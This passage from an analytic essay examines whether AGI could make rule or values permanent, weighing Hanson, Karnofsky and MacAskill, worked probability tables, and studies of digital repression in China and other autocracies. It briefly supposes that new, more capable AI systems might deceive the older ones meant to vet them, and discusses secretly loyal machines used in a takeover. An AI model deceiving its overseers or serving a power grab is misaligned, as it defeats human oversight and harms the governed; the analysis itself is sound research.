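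In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains how software decays. As programmers add features and adapt software to new machines, parts that used to be separate start to depend on one another, which makes each further change harder. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but people almost always end up discarding large systems and writing new ones. Hanson sees similar decay in legal systems and empires, and suspects that a world government would decay too, especially without competitors to force it to improve.

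Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a good reply, at least for stored goals. Software decays mainly because people keep changing it to suit a changing world. An old program that runs on the same machine and does the same job can work as well as it ever did. An institution could keep an untouched copy of its original AI and return to it whenever it liked, whereas cities and firms can't bring back their founders to ask what they meant.

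The reply is weaker for the systems that do the daily work of government. These would have to deal with new weapons, new machines and new kinds of crime, so the institution would have to keep changing them or stop the world from changing. If it eventually had to replace them with completely new systems, each replacement would be a kind of succession, though a safer one than human rulers have managed, because the old systems could examine and test the new ones before handing over power. But if the new systems were much more capable, they might be able to deceive the old ones.

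Decay might also make a government worse without ending it. Hanson cites evidence that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die than young ones. Firms that fall behind can still lose customers to competitors, but a world government would have no competitors. Some historical evidence does support Hanson. In a later note he cites a study of premodern societies by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) as evidence that ancient states became weaker with age. If permanent regimes did the same, their yearly risk of ending would rise over time, but permanence requires that risk to keep falling. The states in that study had human rulers and usually foreign rivals, so they can't show whether an AI institution without rivals would also weaken with age.

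Hanson has since become more worried about permanence. He used to think that no existing form of government could manage the whole world for long. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers futarchy, his proposal for governments to choose policies using betting markets that predict which would best achieve agreed goals. He concedes that a futarchic world government aiming to preserve itself for as long as possible could be quite effective at preventing rivals from emerging. He fears it would let civilisation slowly shrink towards extinction while keeping its residents comfortable. His concession weakens the claim that every world government would be too incompetent to last, but it doesn't settle whether AI systems would keep their goals, because futarchy doesn't depend on AGI.

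### Would competition between states continue?

Hanson also objects that immortal rulers would not necessarily take over the world, since many of them could go on competing indefinitely. He doubts that one AI system or its owner could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else, and thinks MacAskill hasn't shown how anyone could gain permanent control without such a leap. *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't answer this, because it assumes that a dominant institution already exists.

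Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his own argument that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could largely remove ageing, generational change, natural disasters and the limits on governments' control of their own societies. He is much less sure that it could remove competition between societies, because advanced technology would not obviously stop governments from attacking one another.

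Karnofsky gives several reasons competition might end anyway. AI that automated scientific research could advance so fast that a lead of a few months equalled several centuries of progress, enough for one country to dominate the rest. The major powers might instead foresee that outcome and agree to divide space among themselves. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack, so that whoever arrived first could stay.

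An agreement to divide up territory would normally be hard to trust, since each side could break it once it became stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let countries make commitments that they could not later withdraw, including a promise to retaliate against an attack even when doing so would hurt them too. Several rulers might then hold power permanently, each secure within his own borders. But each side would have to verify that the other's AI systems would carry out the promise. A system built to retaliate regardless of the consequences could also start a disastrous war if it mistook an accident for an attack.

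Karnofsky, like Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that the chances of avoiding lock-in shrink over time, because a government that wants lock-in could need only a few years in power to make it last indefinitely. The argument is sound if every society always has some minimum chance of choosing lock-in and the choice can't be reversed. It fails if competition keeps undoing attempts at lock-in, or if people find a lasting way to prevent them.

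Even a power that controlled all of humanity could eventually face competition from aliens. Hanson expects such a power to meet them in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think the first encounter is probably billions of years away. Its rule would then not be strictly permanent, but this would make no practical difference to people living under it in the first million years.

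If competition never ended, no ruler could be sure of staying in power. Karnofsky thinks the outcome might still be predictable in important ways, because constant competition could fill the galaxy with whichever digital beings worked hardest and fought most aggressively for resources. The long-run future would then be largely fixed, even though nobody was permanently in charge.

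## Whether AI changes keeping power more than taking it

If AGI could make rule permanent, it might help people who already hold power more than people trying to take it. More precisely, the claim is that AI would multiply the chance of keeping power, once someone has it, by more than the chance of taking it.

People have often seized states without AI. About half of the coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded, so even perfect tools could at most have doubled that rate. Nobody has ever made rule permanent, so AI could change the odds of keeping power far more. That doesn't show that it will, since some goals are impossible with any tools.

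Many rulers also don't need to seize power, because they already have it. According to *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Unless the rulers of those countries try to conquer others, AI can only help them stay in power, and they can start using it for that before robot armies exist.

### A worked comparison

Suppose, using invented figures, that without AI an attempt to take over a state has a 2% chance of success. A successful plotter then has a 50% chance of consolidating his power and, if he does, a 0.1% chance of entrenching it. AI might raise the chance of seizing power to 10%, or it might raise the chance of entrenching it to 30%.

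| | Seizure | Consolidation | Entrenchment | Permanent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |
| AI helps only with seizure | 10% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |
| AI helps only with entrenchment | 2% | 50% | 30% | 0.3% (about 1 in 333) |
| AI helps with both | 10% | 50% | 30% | 1.5% (about 1 in 67) |

Help with seizure multiplies the chance of permanent rule by 5, while help with entrenchment multiplies it by 300. Help with consolidation can at most double the chance of permanent rule here, because consolidation already has a 50% chance of succeeding.

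The factor of 300 depends on how much AI could raise a very small chance of entrenchment. If AI raised that chance only to 0.3%, the chance of permanent rule would triple, which is a smaller increase than the one from AI's help with seizing power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue for a much larger rise, but their argument applies to an institution that already dominates the world. For a ruler who controls only one country, the chance may be closer to 0.3%.

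AI's help with seizing power and its help with keeping it also increase each other's effect, so AI that makes power easier to keep makes each successful seizure more dangerous. If entrenchment is almost impossible, the fivefold rise in successful seizures adds only 0.004 percentage points to the chance of permanent rule. If the chance of entrenchment is 30%, the same rise adds 1.2 points.

Over the next few decades, the ranking reverses. With a constant yearly hazard h, a ruler who has consolidated his power can expect to rule for

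(1 − e^(−30h)) / h

of the next 30 years. At a hazard of 7% that is about 12.5 years. If AI cut the hazard to zero, he would rule for all 30, or 2.4 times as long. Halving the hazard, a more modest achievement, would give him 18.6 years, or 1.5 times as long. But raising the chance of seizure fivefold would multiply the expected years of rule by 5, because five times as many attempts would produce a ruler.

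In this example, the fivefold rise in seizures has a larger effect than the complete removal of the hazard over periods shorter than about 71 years, and a smaller effect over longer ones. A dictator already in office doesn't need to seize his own country, so over any period AI can only matter by helping him stay.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence on whether AI helps rulers control a population comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. It identifies 28,023 contracts in which police departments and other public security bodies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

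Local authorities bought more of this technology after unrest in their prefecture, a unit of local government below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with more of it might have more protests even if it prevents some. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility, which affect whether people protest on a given day but which the police can't control. If facial recognition reduces unrest, weather that usually favours protest should have less effect where the police already have more of the technology.

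They found that one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by a quarter, and one standard deviation more of both AI and cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies. The latter result makes it less likely that well-run local governments simply had both more technology and fewer protests.

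The evidence for the one-quarter reduction is fairly weak. In the main calculation it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so if AI had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would still appear by chance up to one time in ten. The evidence is stronger when Beraja and colleagues allow for differences in population. Unlike the weather, police purchases of AI were not random, and prefectures that bought more may also have changed their policing in other ways. Accounting for past police hiring hardly changed the result, but other changes are harder to measure.

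Most of the unrest was local, and stopping a local protest is very different from saving a regime. Beraja and colleagues conclude that some of the Chinese state's power to coerce people comes from AI, but they do not claim that the country's political stability rests mainly on it.

AI also seems to have replaced some police labour. Police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after they bought AI, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is an early, partial case of machines replacing a ruler's supporters, although officers who scan video are easier to replace than troops who can put down a mutiny.

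The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after their first public security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, including software for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues argue that repression and innovation can therefore reinforce each other. Exports could spread the benefit to rulers whose own countries have no AI industry.

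### Digital repression and the survival of regimes

A government that faces fewer protests does not necessarily stay in power longer. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) tested both protest and length of rule across the world's dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. They combined expert ratings of six practices into one index: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and creating state-controlled social media. Governments can do most of this without AI, so the results apply to AI only indirectly.

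A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of at least one protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a usual 58%. This comparison follows the same regimes over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as wealth or history, can't easily explain the drop.

In Cambodia, thousands of people protested against a fraudulent election in 2013. The government blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafes in one province and later created a "Cyber War Team" to watch for opposition online. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one by 2017. But the government also used brute force against the protesters, so it's unclear how much the digital measures achieved by themselves.

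The evidence on whether digital repression helps regimes survive is mixed. The data include 41 regime collapses, and a regime's average chance of collapse was about 3.7% a year. When Frantz and colleagues compared regimes with one another, a one-unit higher digital repression score was associated with a chance of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. This difference was not statistically significant under two other standard methods, and it may exist because regimes that were already secure had more money and skill to devote to digital repression. When they compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

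If the larger estimate is right and digital repression causes the whole difference, the fall in the yearly hazard from 3.7% to 2.4% would raise the average life of a regime from 27 years to about 42. Its expected time in power over the next 30 years would rise from 18 years to 21. These tools might keep a regime in power for an extra decade or so, but they would not make it permanent, since its chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be less than one in ten billion.

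Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright make a bolder case in another analysis, which Democracy Digest summarises. They point out that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but for nearly 25 years since then, and they link the change to digital tools. The same rise could occur if fewer new dictatorships began or the weakest ones had already fallen, because those that remained would be older on average. One regime in the data, the monarchy of Oman, dates from 1741 by their count.

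Digital tools also don't appear to replace violence. Frantz and colleagues found that when a regime increased digital repression, torture and political killings tended to increase too. They argue that surveillance helps a regime identify which people to attack. In Egypt, the government used software on dissidents' phones to track them and read their files, then arrested at least 33 opposition figures. If surveillance leads to more arrests, a ruler still needs people who are willing to carry them out.

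Surveillance of the public also does little against threats from a ruler's own allies. In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) object that earlier research has mostly studied how autocrats repress ordinary people, although insiders remove most of the leaders who fall. But the threat may be shifting from coups toward protests. In the data that Frantz and colleagues used, coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9% of those that fell from 2001 to 2017. The share that fell to protests rose from 16% to 23%. The later shares represent only about four coups and nine or ten protest movements, so a few cases could change the trend.

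If protests account for a quarter of a ruler's 7% yearly risk of losing power, and AI halves that part by helping him control protests, his total risk falls to about 6.1%. His expected rule over the next 30 years rises from 12.5 years to 13.7. If AI changes keeping power more than taking it, most of the gain would have to come from somewhere else, such as machines that replace soldiers, and no study has data on that.

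Rulers also don't always use the technology they have. Daminov, who compared 83 non-democratic regimes, notes that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some less advanced ones use it much more. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) points out that people who want to organise against a government plan around the technology they expect it to use. A tool that works well at first may become less effective once protesters learn to cover their faces or leave their phones at home.

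### Where seizure is the main barrier

A would-be dictator in a stable democracy must first seize the power that an existing dictator already has. *Extreme power concentration* notes that mature democracies almost never have coups and that democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship. The 50% success rate of past coups is therefore a poor guide to how much AI could change in these countries.

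Suppose a plotter in a stable democracy has a 0.001% chance of success without AI and a 1% chance with it. AI then multiplies the chance of permanent rule by 1,000, more than the factor of 300 from entrenchment in the earlier example. In this case, the argument about room for improvement favours seizure, because almost nobody has taken over a stable democracy either.

This matters beyond the democracies themselves. If permanent rule requires dominance over the whole world, the ruler of a small, poor autocracy has little chance of it, however closely he watches his people. The ruler of a leading AI power would have a much better chance, but if that power is a democracy, someone would first have to seize control of it.

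But a leading power might already be an autocracy. Beraja and colleagues count China among the world's leading producers of commercial AI. Its rulers don't need a coup to take power, and a large lead in AI might let them dominate other countries. So how much seizing power matters for permanent rule depends partly on which states lead when the technology for permanent rule arrives.

Tools for keeping control can also help someone take it. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six AI systems for surveillance and policing in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found the features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly between the two. The features included gathering administrative data for law enforcement,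 gaps in regulation, and users who ignored procedures meant to give humans oversight.

If a democratic government builds a police database for ordinary crime, a later leader who wants to dismantle legal checks could use it to watch opponents. That surveillance would be part of taking power as well as keeping it. Sania and colleagues did not test how often this happens or whether any of the systems prolonged a government's rule. They chose only systems with enough public information in English, and secret ones may work differently.

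### A larger prize and more attempts

Easier entrenchment could also lead to more seizures, because power that lasts longer is worth more to the person who takes it. A plotter's choice resembles that of an officer deciding whether to join a coup. If V is the value he puts on ruling and C the cost to him of failure, he makes an attempt when his chance of success is above

C / (C + V)

Suppose a plotter values each year of rule at 1 and failure, such as prison or execution, at -50. If he expects to rule for 12.5 years, he will try to seize power only if he thinks his chance of success is above 80%. If AI would let him rule for 30 years, he will try at anything above about 63%. Plotters who put their chances between those two figures would now try, even though AI had done nothing to help them seize power.

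As in Capozza's account of coups, the success rate would be a poor measure of the danger. It might fall while the number of successful seizures rose, because more plotters would act on worse odds.

People often cite this argument as a reason to worry about seizure, but it also supports the claim that AI matters most for keeping power, because better prospects of keeping power cause the extra attempts to seize it. However, researchers can't measure AI's effects on the two phases separately, because a change in how long rulers last will partly show up as a change in how often people try to become rulers.

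As long as plotters need other people's help, the prospect of permanent rule could make those people harder to recruit. If they expect machines to replace them soon after the takeover, they would gain little from a longer regime, and they would be helping someone they could never remove. Defenders would also have more to lose from a ruler who might stay for good.

### Whether AI would misinform dictators

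AI could also weaken a ruler by giving him a false picture of his country. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their rulers' beliefs and fantasies. Farrell restated part of the case in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023). When an official's career depends on a figure, he has a reason to falsify it, and an AI system trained on false figures will produce false conclusions.

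*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a dictator safer for now but means he would suffer more if he later lost power. He then chooses advisers more for loyalty than competence and makes worse decisions. AI advisers might be both loyal and competent, but they would still depend on reports from frightened officials.

Citizens distort the data too. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem": people under repression hide what they think, so the data are less useful for training AI. Suppose 30% of people oppose a government. If half of them say so online, 100,000 posts from a cross-section of the public might contain 15,000 hostile ones for a censorship system to learn from. If fear leaves only one opponent in thirty willing to speak, there might be only 1,000, and those might use hints and code words that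 don't resemble what angry people would write if they stopped being afraid.

Yang tested the idea on censorship in China. He reports, in a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), that AI censored less accurately where there was already more censorship and repression. The loss of accuracy was greater in a crisis, when people revealed what they really thought. That is the worst time for a ruler's censorship to fail, because a few days of unexpected protest can bring down a regime that looked secure for decades. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang adds that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem.

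The problem is smaller for tools that don't depend on people stating honest opinions. Facial recognition can identify people who are too frightened to say what they think, and phone locations and payments reveal who met whom. A ruler could therefore be badly mistaken about why people were angry and still arrest the organisers. The results from *AI-tocracy* fit this pattern, since the Chinese police had some success with a technology that identifies people, whereas Yang studied one that has to judge what they write.

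Yang found that the existence of the free world can also improve a dictatorship's censorship AI. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts argue that data from democracies are valuable to repressive AI. People abroad openly write the criticisms that people at home keep to themselves, and a censor can train his system on those criticisms.

Six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that government control of the media already affects the output of language models through their training data. Some people hope that AI will weaken dictatorships because chatbots are hard to censor, an argument that Truex sets against the fear of total control in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, but a government may not need to censor a chatbot if it can influence what the chatbot learns. This influence could help a ruler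 persuade his people, but it could also mislead him if he asks a model about public opinion and gets his own propaganda back.

False information is more likely to shorten a dictator's rule if someone can take advantage of his mistakes. He may lose a war if he misjudges a neighbour's army, or be killed if he misjudges his own officers. But a ruler with obedient machines and no foreign rivals could make terrible decisions for the people he governed and remain in power. The objection therefore applies most strongly to rulers who still have capable enemies, as all rulers do today.

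World domination would remove those enemies, but it would also end the supply of honest data from free countries. Caplan expected isolation to help a totalitarian world government, but Yang's evidence suggests it would hurt the government's censors. They could still train their systems on text written before the takeover, though it would become less useful as people found new grievances and new ways to hide them.

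## Making a ruler permanent and making a set of values permanent

A ruler who never loses power may still change what he does with it, and his aims may outlive him. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. After she died in 1558, her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. The same family kept the throne, but the state's religious aims reversed. Pope Innocent III's aim of eliminating the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, outlasted him. He launched a crusade against them in 1209 and died seven years later, but others continued the project, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

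MacAskill gives both examples in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his essay for Forethought. They show that who makes decisions and what goals those decisions serve can last for different lengths of time. Entrenchment makes the decision-maker permanent and value lock-in makes the goals permanent, so a society can have both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Aims fixed | Aims can change |
|---|---|---|
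| **Ruler fixed** | Copies of Stalin that never revise their goals | An ageless dictator who can still change his mind |
| **Rulers can change** | Elected governments under a constitution that AGI enforces | Nearly all of history so far |

### The four combinations

MacAskill's imagined regime of Stalin copies comes closest to making both the ruler and his values permanent, but copying alone would preserve only the ruler. The real Stalin defended limited private trade in the mid-1920s and abolished it a few years later, so a copy made in 1926 might have governed quite differently from one made in 1930. To preserve his values too, someone would have to stop the copies from revising them, or keep replacing the copies with the original.

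An ageless dictator with obedient machines could hold power for a thousand years and still change his aims. He might convert to a new religion, or decide after two centuries to hold elections. MacAskill accepts that many futures could remain possible under such a ruler, but still expects the dictatorship to have lasting effects, because a dictator may well want to make his power permanent and has little reason to examine his own values.

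Values could also stay fixed while rulers changed. Suppose a country held free elections forever, but its police and military machines would not enforce any law that broke a constitution nobody could amend. Voters could replace the president but not the constitution's values. As a looser example, MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have made some of their values last for a very long time. Those values have survived for more than two centuries in a modified but recognisable form. If the United States won the race to superintelligence, and AGI then enforced institutions based on liberal ideas, the founders would have steered the long-run future after their deaths.

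For most of history, neither rulers nor aims have stayed fixed, but MacAskill doesn't think this shows that they never will. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that constant change can end. The ball stops because of friction, so the argument also needs a reason to expect history to settle. MacAskill's answer is that change has continued because people have lacked the technology to control the future. They die, can't choose the next generation's values, and can't build institutions that reliably represent them after death.

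### Technologies that preserve a ruler or his aims

MacAskill describes four technologies that could remove those limits. The first is a constitution enforced by AGI, which would preserve aims without depending on any particular ruler. Its founders would train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. They would then either let the AGI run the country or build every police and military machine to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI wherever the text was unclear. The machines would also look for anyone trying to build machines with other loyalties. Officials would periodically reload the original AGI to check its successors for the drift described earlier.

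MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of the founders James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. But the two disagreed in 1791, when Madison argued that the Constitution gave Congress no power to create a national bank and Hamilton argued that it did. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating one. A judge who could consult the founders would still have to choose which one to ask, and at what age. An AGI might give more consistent answers, but whoever trained it would already have made a similar choice.

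Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty while each keeps its own government. MacAskill thinks each could in principle verify that the other's machines would obey the treaty, if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. He adds that both might want such a treaty, though not necessarily a permanent one, because it could help them avoid a war.

Biological or digital immortality would preserve a ruler more reliably than his aims, since, as Hanson notes, people's values change even within a normal lifetime. But an immortal ruler could want to rule forever out of ordinary selfishness, whereas a mortal one has to care about a cause, a family or a nation to mind much what happens after he dies.

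Rulers might also choose what the next generation wants. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose designers will choose their preferences. He thinks people could eventually choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely supported him. If its members were certain never to rebel, he would not need to watch them, so his rule could be permanent without being totalitarian.

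This would preserve a ruler if the new citizens were designed to be loyal to him personally, since they would follow him even if he abandoned his doctrine. Citizens designed to be loyal to the doctrine would preserve a set of values instead, and might overthrow him if he abandoned it.

Strong self-modification, the ability to choose one's own beliefs and preferences precisely, could make a permanent ruler's values permanent too. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would change his mind. MacAskill is also concerned about preferences that protect themselves, such as wanting to obey a certain teacher and wanting to go on wanting it. Someone might adopt such a preference in a moment of enthusiasm and never wish to remove it. An ageless ruler who did this would stay in power with the aims he happened to have at the time.

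### Why values might matter more than rulers

MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime. He includes values that specify how they should be revised, such as a commitment to follow the conclusions of fair debate. He gives little argument for this view, but a simple comparison supports it. A dictator's subjects might notice no difference if a stranger with exactly the same aims and abilities replaced him overnight, but their lives could change completely if he stayed and began to pursue their welfare instead of glory.

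*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a related reason for studying fanaticism instead of totalitarianism. It argues that fanaticism better captures what people want for its own sake, which plausibly matters most as superintelligent AI approaches. It also counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. That record is only partly relevant to a ruler with AI, because fanatical beliefs helped those regimes recruit soldiers and informers, whom machines could replace. But the beliefs also determined whom the regimes killed, and a ruler's beliefs could still do that if he had no human helpers.

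Making a ruler permanent and making a set of values permanent can't always be separated. If a ruler mainly wants to be rich, admired and obeyed, making that aim permanent also makes him permanent, or at least leaves his machines serving his memory. People may also care who governs them, not only how well they are governed. A population that lived well under rules it could never change might reasonably object that it had no say in them, even if it would have chosen the same rules.

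### Whether a ruler should bind his machines

A ruler who wants his project to outlive him has to decide whether his AI systems should ultimately follow fixed values or his orders.

Fixed values would protect a ruler's project from his successors but would also restrict him. Suppose he builds an AI army to hold a disputed province at any cost, and twenty years later wants to give it up in exchange for peace. The army would refuse, and if he had also told it to stop anyone who tried to surrender the province, it would treat him as an enemy.

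Machines that follow his orders would let him correct such a mistake. They would also carry out a foolish order he gave in anger, or any order from someone who had stolen his credentials. When he died, whoever inherited those credentials could reverse everything he had done.

Invented figures show how the choice depends on time. Suppose that under personal command there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster, because someone steals the credentials or the ruler gives a ruinous order. Suppose also that any values he wrote down today would have a 40% chance of containing a mistake just as bad. The chance of disaster within T years under personal command is

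1 − 0.99^T

which is 26% after 30 years and 87% after 200. It passes 40% after about 51 years. A ruler who cares only about the next 30 years should therefore keep personal command, and one who cares about the next 200 should bind his machines. If he thought he could reduce the chance of a mistake by reflecting for longer, he might wait before binding them.

An obvious compromise is for the machines to obey the ruler while he is alive and of sound mind, and the fixed values afterwards. But the machines would have to decide when he had died or lost his mind. Rivals who preferred the fixed values to the ruler would have a reason to kill him or forge evidence that he was dead. If the ruler were immortal, the fixed values might never take effect.

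He could instead tell the machines to do whatever he would want after long reflection. If he could overrule their conclusions, though, they would still be following his orders. If he could not, he might be governed by a version of himself that he didn't recognise.

A ruler may have to place binding limits on his AI systems early, before he has thought carefully about his aims, because his allies have no other guarantee that he will keep his promises. If he could prove that his AI systems would never harm them, they might help him take power or surrender without a fight. Promises he made to win support in a crisis could then remain in force long after it ended.

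How permanent a set of values becomes depends largely on who can amend the rules. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that anyone who aligns a superintelligence must choose a chain of command or a constitution for it to follow. It says the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say whenever the constitution was unclear or needed changing. A board with that power could rewrite the constitution's values, so the constitution would make very little permanent. If nobody could change it, the people who wrote the first version would set the rules for everyone who came later.

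### Would a permanent dictator have bad values?

If one person could settle the aims of a whole civilisation, his character would matter a great deal. MacAskill thinks that people likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He thinks extremely bad outcomes, such as a ruler torturing his enemies for entertainment, are more likely under such people than under an average person. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) agrees that people willing to take over are more likely to have such traits. He adds that people vary enormously in how moral they are, so the worst could be very bad.

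AI might weaken this tendency. Past dictators had to intimidate colleagues and outmanoeuvre rivals for years, which favoured ruthless people. Someone who took power with AI might instead need technical understanding and good timing, and fewer of the political skills that go with cruelty. This would depend on how they took power. The head of an AI project who used secretly loyal machines would need to be a patient liar, and an elected leader who dismantled the courts would still need many of the old skills.

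A ruler might also behave better once he was secure. Davidson notes that cruel people often have practical reasons for treating others badly, and that a world leader with advanced technology and plenty of everything would have fewer such reasons. Much of the suffering under past rulers came from greed, fear or bad information. King Leopold II of Belgium's agents brutalised the people of the Congo to make them collect rubber, which a ruler with robots could obtain without forced labour. But Davidson also recognises that security would not remove sadism or the wish for revenge. And Leopold was much less brutal to the Belgians, who could hold him to account, than to the Congolese. No ruler has ever been completely secure, so history can't show which effect would be stronger.

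MacAskill's second point is that a dictator would escape the pressure of open debate. Moral progress often depends on people having to justify their views to others who disagree, and a dictator would never have to face opposing arguments. He could ask an honest AI adviser to criticise him, but he could also choose one that flattered him.

Open debate may not survive AI in a free society either. If AI systems become much better than people at persuasion, the views that spread may be those backed by the most computing power rather than the best arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI already beats debate champions makes this worry more serious. A dictator who cared about moral progress could protect debate by banning such persuasion. But a free society could also restrict manipulative AI, and even if free societies did lose their advantage, that would be no reason to expect a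 dictator to want criticism.

Some values would resist even a very long debate. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that fanatical ideologies resist change by design, because they forbid questioning and treat doubters as evil. Malevolent people who approve of their own malevolence would resist change too. More time and better advice would therefore help most with rulers who were already willing to listen.

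MacAskill also argues that dictatorship loses what he calls gains from trade between moral views. Suppose one group mainly wants to protect wild nature on Earth and another mainly wants to build cities in space. If they share power, each can get nearly everything it wants. A dictator who cares about only one of these goals doesn't need to bargain with anyone, and may neglect the other even though he would give up very little by pursuing it.

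Even if dictators were no worse than average, giving one person permanent control would be a gamble. Suppose 5% of people would use absolute power sadistically. A ruler chosen at random would have a 5% chance of being sadistic, while a ruling group of five chosen at random would have only about a 0.1% chance of having a sadistic majority. People who seize power together may share the same faults, so a real group would probably offer less protection than this. Still, the comparison shows why the main worry, which is about the worst dictators, remains even if the average dictator is not unusually bad.

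### The case for making some protections permanent

The danger of bad rulers is a reason to make some values very hard to change. A ban on torture, for example, would protect people most if no future ruler could lift it. MacAskill has described a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. An AGI-enforced constitution could guarantee free speech, regular elections and a right to emigrate, and leave nearly everything else to later generations.

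Unlike a complete set of values, such protections are meant to keep other choices open, but they could still go badly wrong in a world nobody imagined when they were written. A permanent rule of "one person, one vote", for example, could fail if people could copy their minds into computers. If the copies counted as people, someone rich enough to make a hundred million copies of himself could win most elections. If they didn't count, the rule could leave most of the population without a vote forever. MacAskill himself warns that committing to a few minimal moral norms might lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in.

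Forethought proposes making most new commitments explicitly temporary. It cites a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation. Its other example is Intelsat, a multilateral project to build the first global communications satellite network. Countries founded Intelsat under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because they knew the first terms were temporary. In a society of fast digital minds, a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years.

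Expiry dates suit decisions that people don't yet know how to make well, such as what rights AI systems should have, better than they suit protections against a dictator. If a ban on torture needed renewal every 20 years, a ruler who wanted to end it would only have to block one renewal. A better rule might be to let the ban continue by default but allow changes after a long delay and with very broad agreement. A determined future majority could still remove the protection, because the rule has to let it correct mistakes.

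### Value lock-in without a seizure

Values can become permanent without anyone seizing power. A legislature could lawfully adopt an AGI-enforced constitution with no way to amend it, and most of its members might think this was the responsible choice. MacAskill points out that leaving values open to change can seem reckless, since a fascist regime might one day take over. Supporters of democracy could therefore lock in their values for the same reason fascists would.

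Value lock-in could also follow from millions of separate choices. According to the physicist Max Planck, science usually advances because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If parents and AI developers could choose the values of everyone they created, most might choose the values that were respectable at the time, and the next generation would have no dissenters to prove them wrong. People might also face social pressure to alter their own minds so that they could never accept views their community found abhorrent. Election results might then hardly change for a thousand years, even if every election were free.

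A few AI companies already choose the values of systems that many people consult every day. This is not yet value lock-in, because the companies compete, frequently replace their models and can change the rules the models follow. The situation would be closer to lock-in if each generation of AI trained the next to hold the same values, and those systems also did most of the world's work and teaching.

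Competition could produce a similar result without anyone intending it, as in Karnofsky's galaxy of hard-working digital beings. Hanson adds in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that competition could make the fittest values the most common only in a stable universe. Until conditions stopped changing, the values that prevailed could still change.

Karnofsky raises the possibility that settlements in space would be much easier to defend than to attack. Competition might then stop early with the opposite result, permanent owners whose aims could still change. MacAskill considers what would happen if governments let whoever arrived first keep each star system, or auctioned them all. The strongest or richest groups at that moment could then hold most of the universe's resources indefinitely without overthrowing anyone, and would remain free to change their minds about how to use those resources.

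MacAskill wants governments to limit competition between values so that the militarily strongest ideology doesn't win by default. Hanson thinks this could backfire, because he guesses that values would converge much faster under a central power strong enough to regulate competition than under competition itself. A single enforcer could decide which values survived, so much depends on whether several independent governments could enforce the limits on one another.

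## Theories that treat seizing power as settling the future

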